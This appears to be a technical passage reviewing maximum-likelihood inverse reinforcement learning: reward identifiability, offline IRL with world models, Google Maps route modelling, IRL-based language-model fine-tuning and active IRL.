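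In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim and colleagues looked for environments free of such ambiguities. Their analysis, which Cao and colleagues extended, assumes a softmax expert with a deadline and a reward that does not change over time. As the deadline approaches, the expert has fewer future rewards to consider, and on the last step only the immediate reward and a known final reward matter. Comparing the expert's choices in the same state at different times therefore separates immediate from future rewards.

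The reward is then identifiable up to a constant in a deterministic environment if the robot can stay put in the starting state, every state is within d moves of the start, and the task lasts at least d + 1 steps. From the corner of a ten-by-ten grid, d is 18, so 19 steps are enough. The chessboard patrol doesn't meet these conditions because the robot can't stay put. The learner also needs the exact action probabilities at each time step. MLIRL's usual model has no deadline and uses one policy for all time steps, so it can't identify the reward this way.

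### What the curvature leaves out

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a change in the weights leaves the modelled expert's trajectories exactly the same if and only if the shortfall has no curvature in that direction. Such directions are the null directions of the shortfall's matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and they are the same at every value of the weights. The paper also shows that every such change is potential shaping, a change to the reward in places that no policy can reach from the start (a form of missing coverage), or a combination of the two.

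For a single weight and β = 1, the curvature is the expected sum, over a run, of

[Dₖ(s, a) − Σ π(s, b) Dₖ(s, b)]².

The bracketed expression is the one in the likelihood gradient, with the log-sum-exp rule used for the responses Dₖ. The likelihood has little curvature in a weight if the expert seldom reaches states where that weight matters, or if the expert's choice in those states is nearly certain.

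The 2026 guarantee for the weights doesn't need full coverage because it scales squared errors by this curvature. Suppose every run passes the muddy junction, one run in 1,000 also passes a red one, and the true weight is −2.20 for both. The curvature is 0.09 for mud and 0.00009 for red, so an error of 10 in the red weight counts only about as much as an error of 0.32 in the mud weight. But an error of 10 could raise the red weight from −2.20 to 7.8, and the robot would then cross red ground almost every time.

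The theorem partly accounts for such an error, because its guarantee holds only above a minimum number of demonstrations, and that minimum grows at least in inverse proportion to the smallest curvature. Adding the red weight to this model makes the minimum about 1,000 times larger. Even above the minimum, the guarantee weights behaviour by how often it would come up in the expert's own runs. That weighting is wrong for a robot that starts at the red junction every morning.

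The Hessian depends only on the environment model, the features and the weights, so a researcher can compute its null directions before recording any demonstrations and find out which weights the planned recordings could never determine. The researcher can then recompute the Hessian with runs that start in every state to separate the two sources of ambiguity. If a null direction gains curvature, the ambiguity came from missing coverage, and if it stays flat, the ambiguity comes from potential shaping.

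### What a fixed recording can determine

These results assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. A learner that has only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations must estimate them too, and Cao and colleagues point out that counting transitions recovers them only if every state-action pair keeps recurring. Counting provides no estimate for actions that never appear in the recording.

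Suppose an expert takes the dry road at least nine times in ten whenever a muddy one is available, reaching the goal by the dry road is worth 9, and no recording shows where the muddy road leads. With β = 1, the muddy road must be worth at least 2.20 less than the dry one, so at most 6.80. Its worth is the mud weight plus the value of the place where it ends, which could be anything from 0 for a dead end to 9 for the goal. A mud weight of −2.20 or below therefore fits the behaviour wherever the road leads. A weight between −2.20 and 6.80 fits only if the place where the road ends has a low enough value, and a weight above 6.80 never fits.

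The recording therefore gives only a range for how much the expert likes or dislikes mud, and choosing one value from it requires an assumption about where the muddy road leads. If the learner assumes that untried roads lead to the goal, it will conclude that the expert dislikes mud. If it assumes a dead end, it may conclude that the expert likes mud but likes the goal more. Further recordings of an expert who never takes the muddy road will not show where it leads, but a recording of anyone else driving down it would, even a bad driver with different preferences.

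### Thinner coverage in the product automaton

A product automaton spreads the same demonstrations over more states. The 2017 map has 100 cells, but its product can have up to 600 states. A 30-step demonstration that never repeats a cell covers 30% of the map but only 5% of a 600-state product. Up to 100 of the product states belong to the failure stage, which no successful demonstration can enter.

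How much this matters depends again on which weights the stages share. Suppose the ten choices between a dry road and a red one come from different stages of a task: eight before the robot has visited anything, two after it has visited both green cells, and none in between. With the same penalty as before, the fit gives these chances of avoiding red:

| Stage | Recorded choices | One red weight for all stages | Separate red weight for each stage |
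|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visited | 8 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| One green cell visited | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Both green cells visited | 2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Using a separate weight for each stage assumes that choices in one stage carry no evidence about red ground in later ones. A single weight is better for red ground, because red is forbidden at every stage. But for a preference that changes between stages, such as which green cell to head for, a single weight would bring back the problem the automaton was meant to solve. The user has to decide which preferences depend on the stage, and the task formula helps only with the preferences it mentions.

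In the product, the copying feature marks a combination of cell, stage and action, so demonstrations that pass through a cell in one stage leave no mark for the same cell in another. Wen and colleagues still found that success rose sharply when they moved MLIRL to the product, so on their map the benefits of memory and stage-dependent features outweighed the disadvantage of having less data for each combination.

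The larger state space also allows more potential shaping. With unrestricted rewards, the number of undetermined values rises from 100 to as many as 600, and some of them concern the task itself. In the three-cell example, where the robot must visit g before y, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the learner has separate weights for entering the stage "g done", for each step that remains in it, and for the step that completes the task. Changing these weights by −0.9, +0.1 and +1 respectively does not change the policy. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot show whether the expert values visiting g for its own sake or only as a condition for finishing.

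### Finding the fault in a bad policy

A policy may fail in states that the demonstrations don't cover because data is missing, the reward is ambiguous or the features are wrong. The checks below follow from the arguments above, and they matter because fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

| Fault | How to check for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The Hessian is flat or nearly flat for the expert's starting states, but not when runs start everywhere | Demonstrations from new starting points, or a rule that supplies the missing preference |
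| Ambiguous reward | The Hessian stays flat wherever the runs start | Demonstrations under different dynamics or discounting; nothing is needed if the environment will not change |
| Wrong features | The fit predicts new runs on familiar routes well but fails on demonstrations held back from a whole region | Features that apply in both places, and removal of those that only identify the training data |

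Holding back a whole region is important for the last check because most runs held back at random will follow the same routes as the training data, and a copying feature will predict them well.

In the 2017 product run, success was lowest in the corner that no demonstration reached, which suggests that missing data was the problem. But if the copying feature kept the red weight near zero, demonstrations from more starting cells would have given the robot more routes to copy and so raised the success rate without changing the red weight.

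## Results on fixed datasets: simulated control, road routes and language models

Demonstrations from new starting points would solve many of these problems, but a learner often has only recorded data. It can't ask the expert for more demonstrations or try an action to see where it leads. Researchers call this setting offline IRL. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives health care and driving as examples, since trial and error there could hurt people.

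### A world model with a penalty for doubt

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted the single-loop method of 2022 to this setting. The learner is given a few expert trajectories and a much larger dataset of transitions (a state, an action and the next state) without rewards, collected from policies of any quality.

The learner first fits several neural networks to the transitions. Together they form a world model P̂, which predicts the next state and gives a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The learner then looks for the reward under which the expert's actions are most probable, as in other versions of MLIRL, but computes action values with an extra term:

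Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + U(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where V is the log-sum-exp of the action values. U is a penalty that grows as the world model becomes less certain, so the fitted policy stays away from places where the learner doesn't know what would happen.

The penalty also changes what the learner infers about the expert. At the junction where the expert chooses the muddy road one time in ten, the fitted mud weight is −2.20 without a penalty. If the world model predicts poorly on mud and the penalty U is −3 there, the mud weight becomes +0.80, because the expert's choices determine only the sum of the weight and the penalty. The penalty for poor predictions now accounts for the expert's avoidance of mud, and the fitted reward favors mud. The policy still matches the expert's choices while the penalty is in place, but a robot that later plans with the same reward and a perfect model,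 which incurs no penalty, takes the muddy road 69% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the learner needs transition data only for the state-action pairs that the expert visits. Their algorithm maximises a substitute for the likelihood. This substitute is the negative of the maximum causal entropy IRL shortfall, computed with the world model and the penalty. It differs from the true likelihood by at most a constant times the world model's average error on the expert's state-action pairs.

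This result greatly reduces the data that must be collected, but it only guarantees how well the fitted reward predicts the expert, compared with the best-fitting reward under the same penalised model (the +0.80 in the junction example). If the expert never takes the muddy road, the theorem's condition would be met without any recordings of where that road leads, but the mud weight would then depend on where the learner assumes it leads.

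### What the transition data contributes

The tests used simulated robots and D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data. "Medium" transitions came from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" transitions were recorded throughout a policy's training, and "medium-expert" included transitions from an expert-level policy. The table gives average scores over six random seeds with five expert trajectories, or 5,000 steps. Behavioural cloning and ValueDICE, an imitation method that learns a policy without interacting with the environment, used only the expert trajectories.

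| Robot | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

The demonstrations are the same in all three ML-IRL columns, so the differences come from the transitions. On Half-Cheetah, better coverage raised the score from 63% of the expert's to 92%. More demonstrations hardly helped. With medium transitions, Zeng and colleagues reported scores of 7,690 for one expert trajectory, 7,641 for five and 7,706 for ten. This is direct evidence that the coverage of the non-expert data can be the main limit on performance, even when the expert's own behaviour is well recorded.

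On Hopper with medium transitions, offline ML-IRL scored below plain cloning when given five trajectories, and with ten the gap widened to 2,461 against 3,237. Zeng and colleagues describe the shortfalls against the leading method as small, but that is hard to accept here because ValueDICE reached 3,443. A method that relies on a world model can do worse than cloning when the model is poor and the demonstrations are sufficient by themselves.

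The experiments don't show how much the penalty contributes, because every reported run includes it. The researchers also took its form and strength from earlier work that had tuned them for good performance. Someone with only a recording, and no true reward to score against, would have to choose the strength without measuring how well it works.

Another test used a reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a policy on them. The policy did about as well as one trained with a reward fitted directly to the medium-replay data. The robot was the same in both cases, so the result shows transfer between datasets but is weak evidence about transfer to a new environment.

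### Putting the caution into the reward

CLARE is related to MLIRL and is built on maximum entropy IRL. It also learns a world model from mixed data, but it builds caution into the reward itself. Each update lowers the reward of state-action pairs that the current policy reaches in the world model and raises the reward of pairs in the recorded data. The weight of a recorded pair depends on how well the world model predicts at that pair and on a user-set threshold u.

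The formula for these weights removes all the weight from any expert step where the model's uncertainty exceeds the threshold u, and shares it equally among all the recorded steps below the threshold, whether the expert or another driver took them. Suppose the data has 100 expert steps and 900 steps by other drivers, and the model is too uncertain at 40 of the expert's steps and 160 of the others'. The 40% of the weight taken from the expert's uncertain steps goes to 800 steps. Other drivers took 740 of these, so 37% of the behaviour the learner imitates is not the expert's.

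Yue and colleagues tested this with only 10,000 recorded steps, either all from an expert or half from an expert and half from a random policy. They averaged the scores over seven seeds. IQ-Learn usually had the closest scores.

| Robot | Expert data's own score | CLARE, all expert | IQ-Learn, all expert | CLARE, half random | IQ-Learn, half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5,010 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 2,874 | 257 |
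| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,854 | 1,892 | 524 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 375 | 1,960 | −247 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 1,114 | 124 |

CLARE had the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons, four of which used medium-quality data, but it reached less than half the expert's score on Half-Cheetah. In a test with 10,000 expert steps, lower values of the threshold u, which mean more caution, gave better results. The best value varied between tasks, so Yue and colleagues tuned it for each one.

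Each group got bad results from the other's kind of method. Yue and colleagues tested a baseline that put a cautious planner inside ordinary maximum entropy IRL, much as the offline ML-IRL method does, and it never scored above 114. Zeng and colleagues ran CLARE with medium transitions and five expert trajectories, and it scored 841 on Half-Cheetah against 7,641 for their own method. The amount of data probably explains much of this. A world model fitted to 10,000 steps may be too poor for any planner. The medium dataset alone has a million transitions, so nearly all the weight that CLARE takes from the expert would go to the half-trained policy, which is roughly the explanation Zeng and colleagues give.

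The methods also produce different kinds of reward. In offline ML-IRL, the penalty is a separate term that the user can inspect and remove, although it may have biased the weights. CLARE builds caution into the reward itself, so a low value can mean either that the expert disliked something or that nobody recorded it. Yue and colleagues found that a policy trained in the real simulator was more stable with the learned reward than with the true reward, which they attribute to this caution. The caution is useful for control, but it makes the reward a poor description of what the expert wanted.

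### Economists' records

Economists have estimated preferences from fixed records for decades, under the name dynamic discrete choice. They usually can't rerun a person's career or medical history to see the result of a different choice, so they normally work offline. Rawat and Rust connect this work to IRL, and several recent papers treat the two as a single estimation problem: *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). With the log-sum-exp rule, the economists' standard model is maximum-likelihood IRL in the strict sense.

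One idea from this literature deals directly with rewards that no amount of behaviour can separate. The researcher picks an anchor action a₀, such as doing nothing, and assumes that its reward is known, say zero. Setting r(s, a₀) = 0 in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives

v(s) = γ Σ T(s, a₀, s′) v(s′) − (1/β) log π(s, a₀).

Each state contributes one equation and one unknown. When γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution, which then determines the reward of every other action. The learner needs to know how often people choose the anchor action, doing nothing, in each state and where it leads, so a gap remains for any state in which nobody chose it.

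The anchor is an assumption that can't be tested from the observed choices. If doing nothing carries a penalty that varies between states, the fitted reward will still predict behaviour perfectly under the present dynamics, but it may mispredict behaviour if the dynamics change.

### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Modelling drivers' routes was an early application of IRL to real people. Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL for driving data they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained a model on the routes of 25 taxi drivers over more than 100,000 miles. Such a model can recommend routes and predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. For example, a driver who passes the turning for the airport is less likely to be going there.

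The maximum entropy fit here is also a maximum-likelihood fit with log-sum-exp values, because a turn on a road map always leads to the same road.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applies the approach to the world's roads. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns. The training data consisted of 110 million trips by people using navigation, with car trips averaging 9.7 kilometres. The researchers split two weeks of trips by date, training on some days and testing on others.

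Learning a reward has a practical advantage over cloning at this scale. A policy depends on the destination, so a full policy table would need a separate copy for each of the 200 million possible destinations. A reward needs only one value for each turn, which Google can compute in advance and store. When someone asks for directions, Google can then find the best route with an ordinary fast search.

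The difficulty is solving the planning problem during training. The researchers divided the world into regions with a separate model for each, and compressed the map, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. They also introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), an approximation that assumes drivers choose randomly, favouring better options, for the next H turns and then take the best route from there. With an unlimited H, RHIP is maximum entropy IRL. At H = 1, each choice is a softmax over optimal action values, so this version is closest to the MLIRL of 2011. With H = 10, RHIP gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

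### Where the gain came from

The researchers compared several reward functions on car trips in nine cities. One was a weighted sum of features such as travel time and road surface, another was a neural network, and a third gave every stretch of road its own weight. The table shows the percentage of predicted routes that matched the driver's exactly. The existing method, travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, scored 42.7%.

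| Reward | H = 1 | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| A weight for each road | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Network and road weights | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The reward matters far more than the model of how drivers choose. Road weights add about four percentage points, while the best and worst columns always differ by less than one. RHIP's lead has p-values of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, which most researchers would consider inconclusive, although Barnes and colleagues call it statistically significant.

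For the worldwide car model, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The researchers report a relative gain of 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, but only in the test cities. The overlap between predicted and actual routes rose less, from 0.69 to 0.72. The worldwide model has 360 million parameters, and training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over a large cluster.

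Changes that improved accuracy did not always improve likelihood. With RHIP, replacing the weighted sum of features with road weights raised accuracy from 45.5% to 49.3%, but the average negative log-likelihood on test trips worsened from 3.9 to 26.7. Accuracy depends only on which route ranks first, while likelihood also penalizes confident errors. Choosing between these rewards by likelihood alone, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggested for real data, would have meant rejecting the more accurate one.

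### Roads that few people drive

Giving every road its own weight resembles the copying feature of 2017, because each weight applies to one place and provides no information about any other. Road segments appear about 55 times on average in the training trips, but traffic is uneven, so many segments must appear rarely or never.

The design limits the damage by starting road weights at zero and using a penalty to pull them back towards it. The fit changes a weight when recorded drivers use the road or when the current model would send them down it. A road that the model would choose but drivers avoid therefore gets a lower reward, much like the red road that the expert passed up ten times. A road that neither the drivers nor the model would choose keeps a weight of zero, so its reward comes from the neural network, which values every road by its length, surface, speed limit and similar features.

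This should work better than road weights alone, but the researchers don't report accuracy separately for rarely driven roads. The test trips come from the same two weeks as the training trips and mostly cover the same busy roads. In a harder test, the researchers applied each region's model to other regions, and accuracy fell. They interpret this as evidence of local preferences, but it could also mean that the models had fitted details of their own regions that have little to do with preference.

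### What real drivers reveal

A simulated expert usually behaves as the learner's model assumes, so a simulation rarely exposes a wrong assumption about people, but data from real trips can. In the horizon test, for example, drivers were slightly easier to predict on the assumption that they consider many routes nearby and only the best one further on. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, also notes that preferences vary with the means of transport and the local geography. An expert with a single programmed reward would not show this variation.

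Real trips also revealed errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road, and the learner gave it a large positive adjustment. This improved the directions, but the adjustment corrects a mistake in the environment model rather than measuring drivers' preferences, so anyone who later fixed the map would need to remove it.

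We don't know what the drivers wanted. They all had navigation switched on, so some may have followed a route because the app suggested it. Others may have missed a turning. The researchers acknowledge that even after careful cleaning of the data, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's real preferences. Matching more routes is good evidence of better prediction, but only indirect evidence that travellers are better off.

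### Language models

Developers usually adapt a language model to people's wishes in stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses demonstrations, which are prompts with answers written by people. It adjusts the model to maximise the average of log π(y | x), where x is a prompt and y is an answer. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the text before it. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood.

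Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, replaced this with maximum-likelihood IRL. They keep the same likelihood but require the policy to be the best one for some reward r, with a penalty of strength τ for departing from a reference model π_ref:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Their example has one prompt and three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model, and a single demonstration of the third. Supervised fine-tuning gives that answer a probability of 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and 2τ, the IRL version gives it 0.79 and each of the others 0.11. (The paper's own table prints probabilities for the other two answers that are twice as large, so its three probabilities add up to more than 1.)

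The bound on the reward produces this difference. As the bound grows, the IRL answer approaches the fine-tuning answer, and with no bound the two are the same, because for any policy the reference model allows, there is a reward that reproduces it. A learned reward therefore adds something only if it restricts the possible policies or changes how training proceeds.

Li and colleagues tested two algorithms. The first trains a separate reward model to score people's answers above the language model's own, then trains the language model on that reward. When they continued training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 answers, this algorithm led to higher scores than further supervised fine-tuning. However, the same automatic judge selected those answers and scored the results, so the test favours the kind of answers that judge scores highly.

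The second algorithm learns the reward implicitly. Each step makes a demonstrated answer more probable and an answer generated by the model less probable. Li and colleagues derive this from the gradient of the IRL likelihood:

E[∇ log π(y | x)] − E[∇ log π(ỹ | x)],

where y comes from a person and ỹ from the current model. The second term is exactly zero, because a model's probabilities always add up to 1 and so, on average over its own answers, ∇ log π cancels out. What remains is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The algorithm departs from fine-tuning in practice because it uses answers from a slightly older version of the model and passes each comparison through a nonlinear function. Any gain must come from those two choices, which teach the model to move away from its own earlier output.

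The gains were modest. The average score of an already fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters rose from 59.48 to 61.03 on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. SPIN, an existing method that Li and colleagues show is a special case of theirs, reached 61.02. Three other settings of the new algorithm scored between 59.85 and 60.71. The smaller model's average rose from 37.27 to at most 37.69. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell whether the 0.01-point lead over SPIN or the differences between settings are more than noise.

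A more relevant experiment used a dataset in which people had marked one of two answers to each prompt as better. The models were trained only on the better answers. On new prompts, both IRL versions gave the preferred answers higher probability than the rejected ones, while supervised fine-tuning favoured the rejected ones. This suggests that the IRL models learned something about bad answers from the contrast with generated text.

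With language models, unlike in offline control, the learner knows the transitions exactly and can generate unlimited text. Coverage is still limited because the demonstrations contain no human judgement of the generated text, and the algorithm treats that text as worse than a person's answer even when it isn't. Here the reference model makes the policy cautious by keeping it near text that was already likely, whether or not any demonstration covers the topic.

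### Asking the expert where it matters

A learner can collect the missing demonstrations instead of acting cautiously without them. In active IRL, the learner chooses the situation for the expert's next demonstration. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people's time is scarce, so it makes sense to request demonstrations where they would be most informative. In most earlier methods, the expert gave only the right action in isolated states, whereas in the 2025 method the expert gives whole trajectories.

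The learner needs a measure of its uncertainty, which plain MLIRL doesn't provide because it returns a single set of weights. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses a Bayesian distribution over rewards, and its example has unknown rewards for mud, water and lava. For each possible starting state, the method calculates the expected information gain, which is how much a demonstration from that state should reduce the uncertainty on average.

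For example, suppose the learner knows that the mud weight is −2.20 but considers red weights of −2.20 and +2.20 equally likely for the red road across the river. Another choice between dry road and mud would provide no information about red. One choice at the red junction would provide about half of the one bit needed to settle the question. If the expert avoids red there, the probability that the expert dislikes it rises from 50% to 90%.

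*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to changes in the environment. The learner has a fixed set of possible dynamics and, in each round, chooses which one the expert will demonstrate under. It first cycles through the set until its estimate is reliable, then requests the demonstration it expects to be most informative. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward under any dynamics in the set falls roughly as 1/n, however many dynamics the set contains. For dynamics outside the set, the bound on this loss includes an error that more rounds can't remove.

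In the most favourable comparison, this learner needed five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Its reward also worked best under dynamics that the learner had never encountered. The method needs an expert who remains available and someone who can change the environment between rounds. A laboratory can arrange that for a robot arm, but Google can't have drivers repeat last month's trips on an altered road network.
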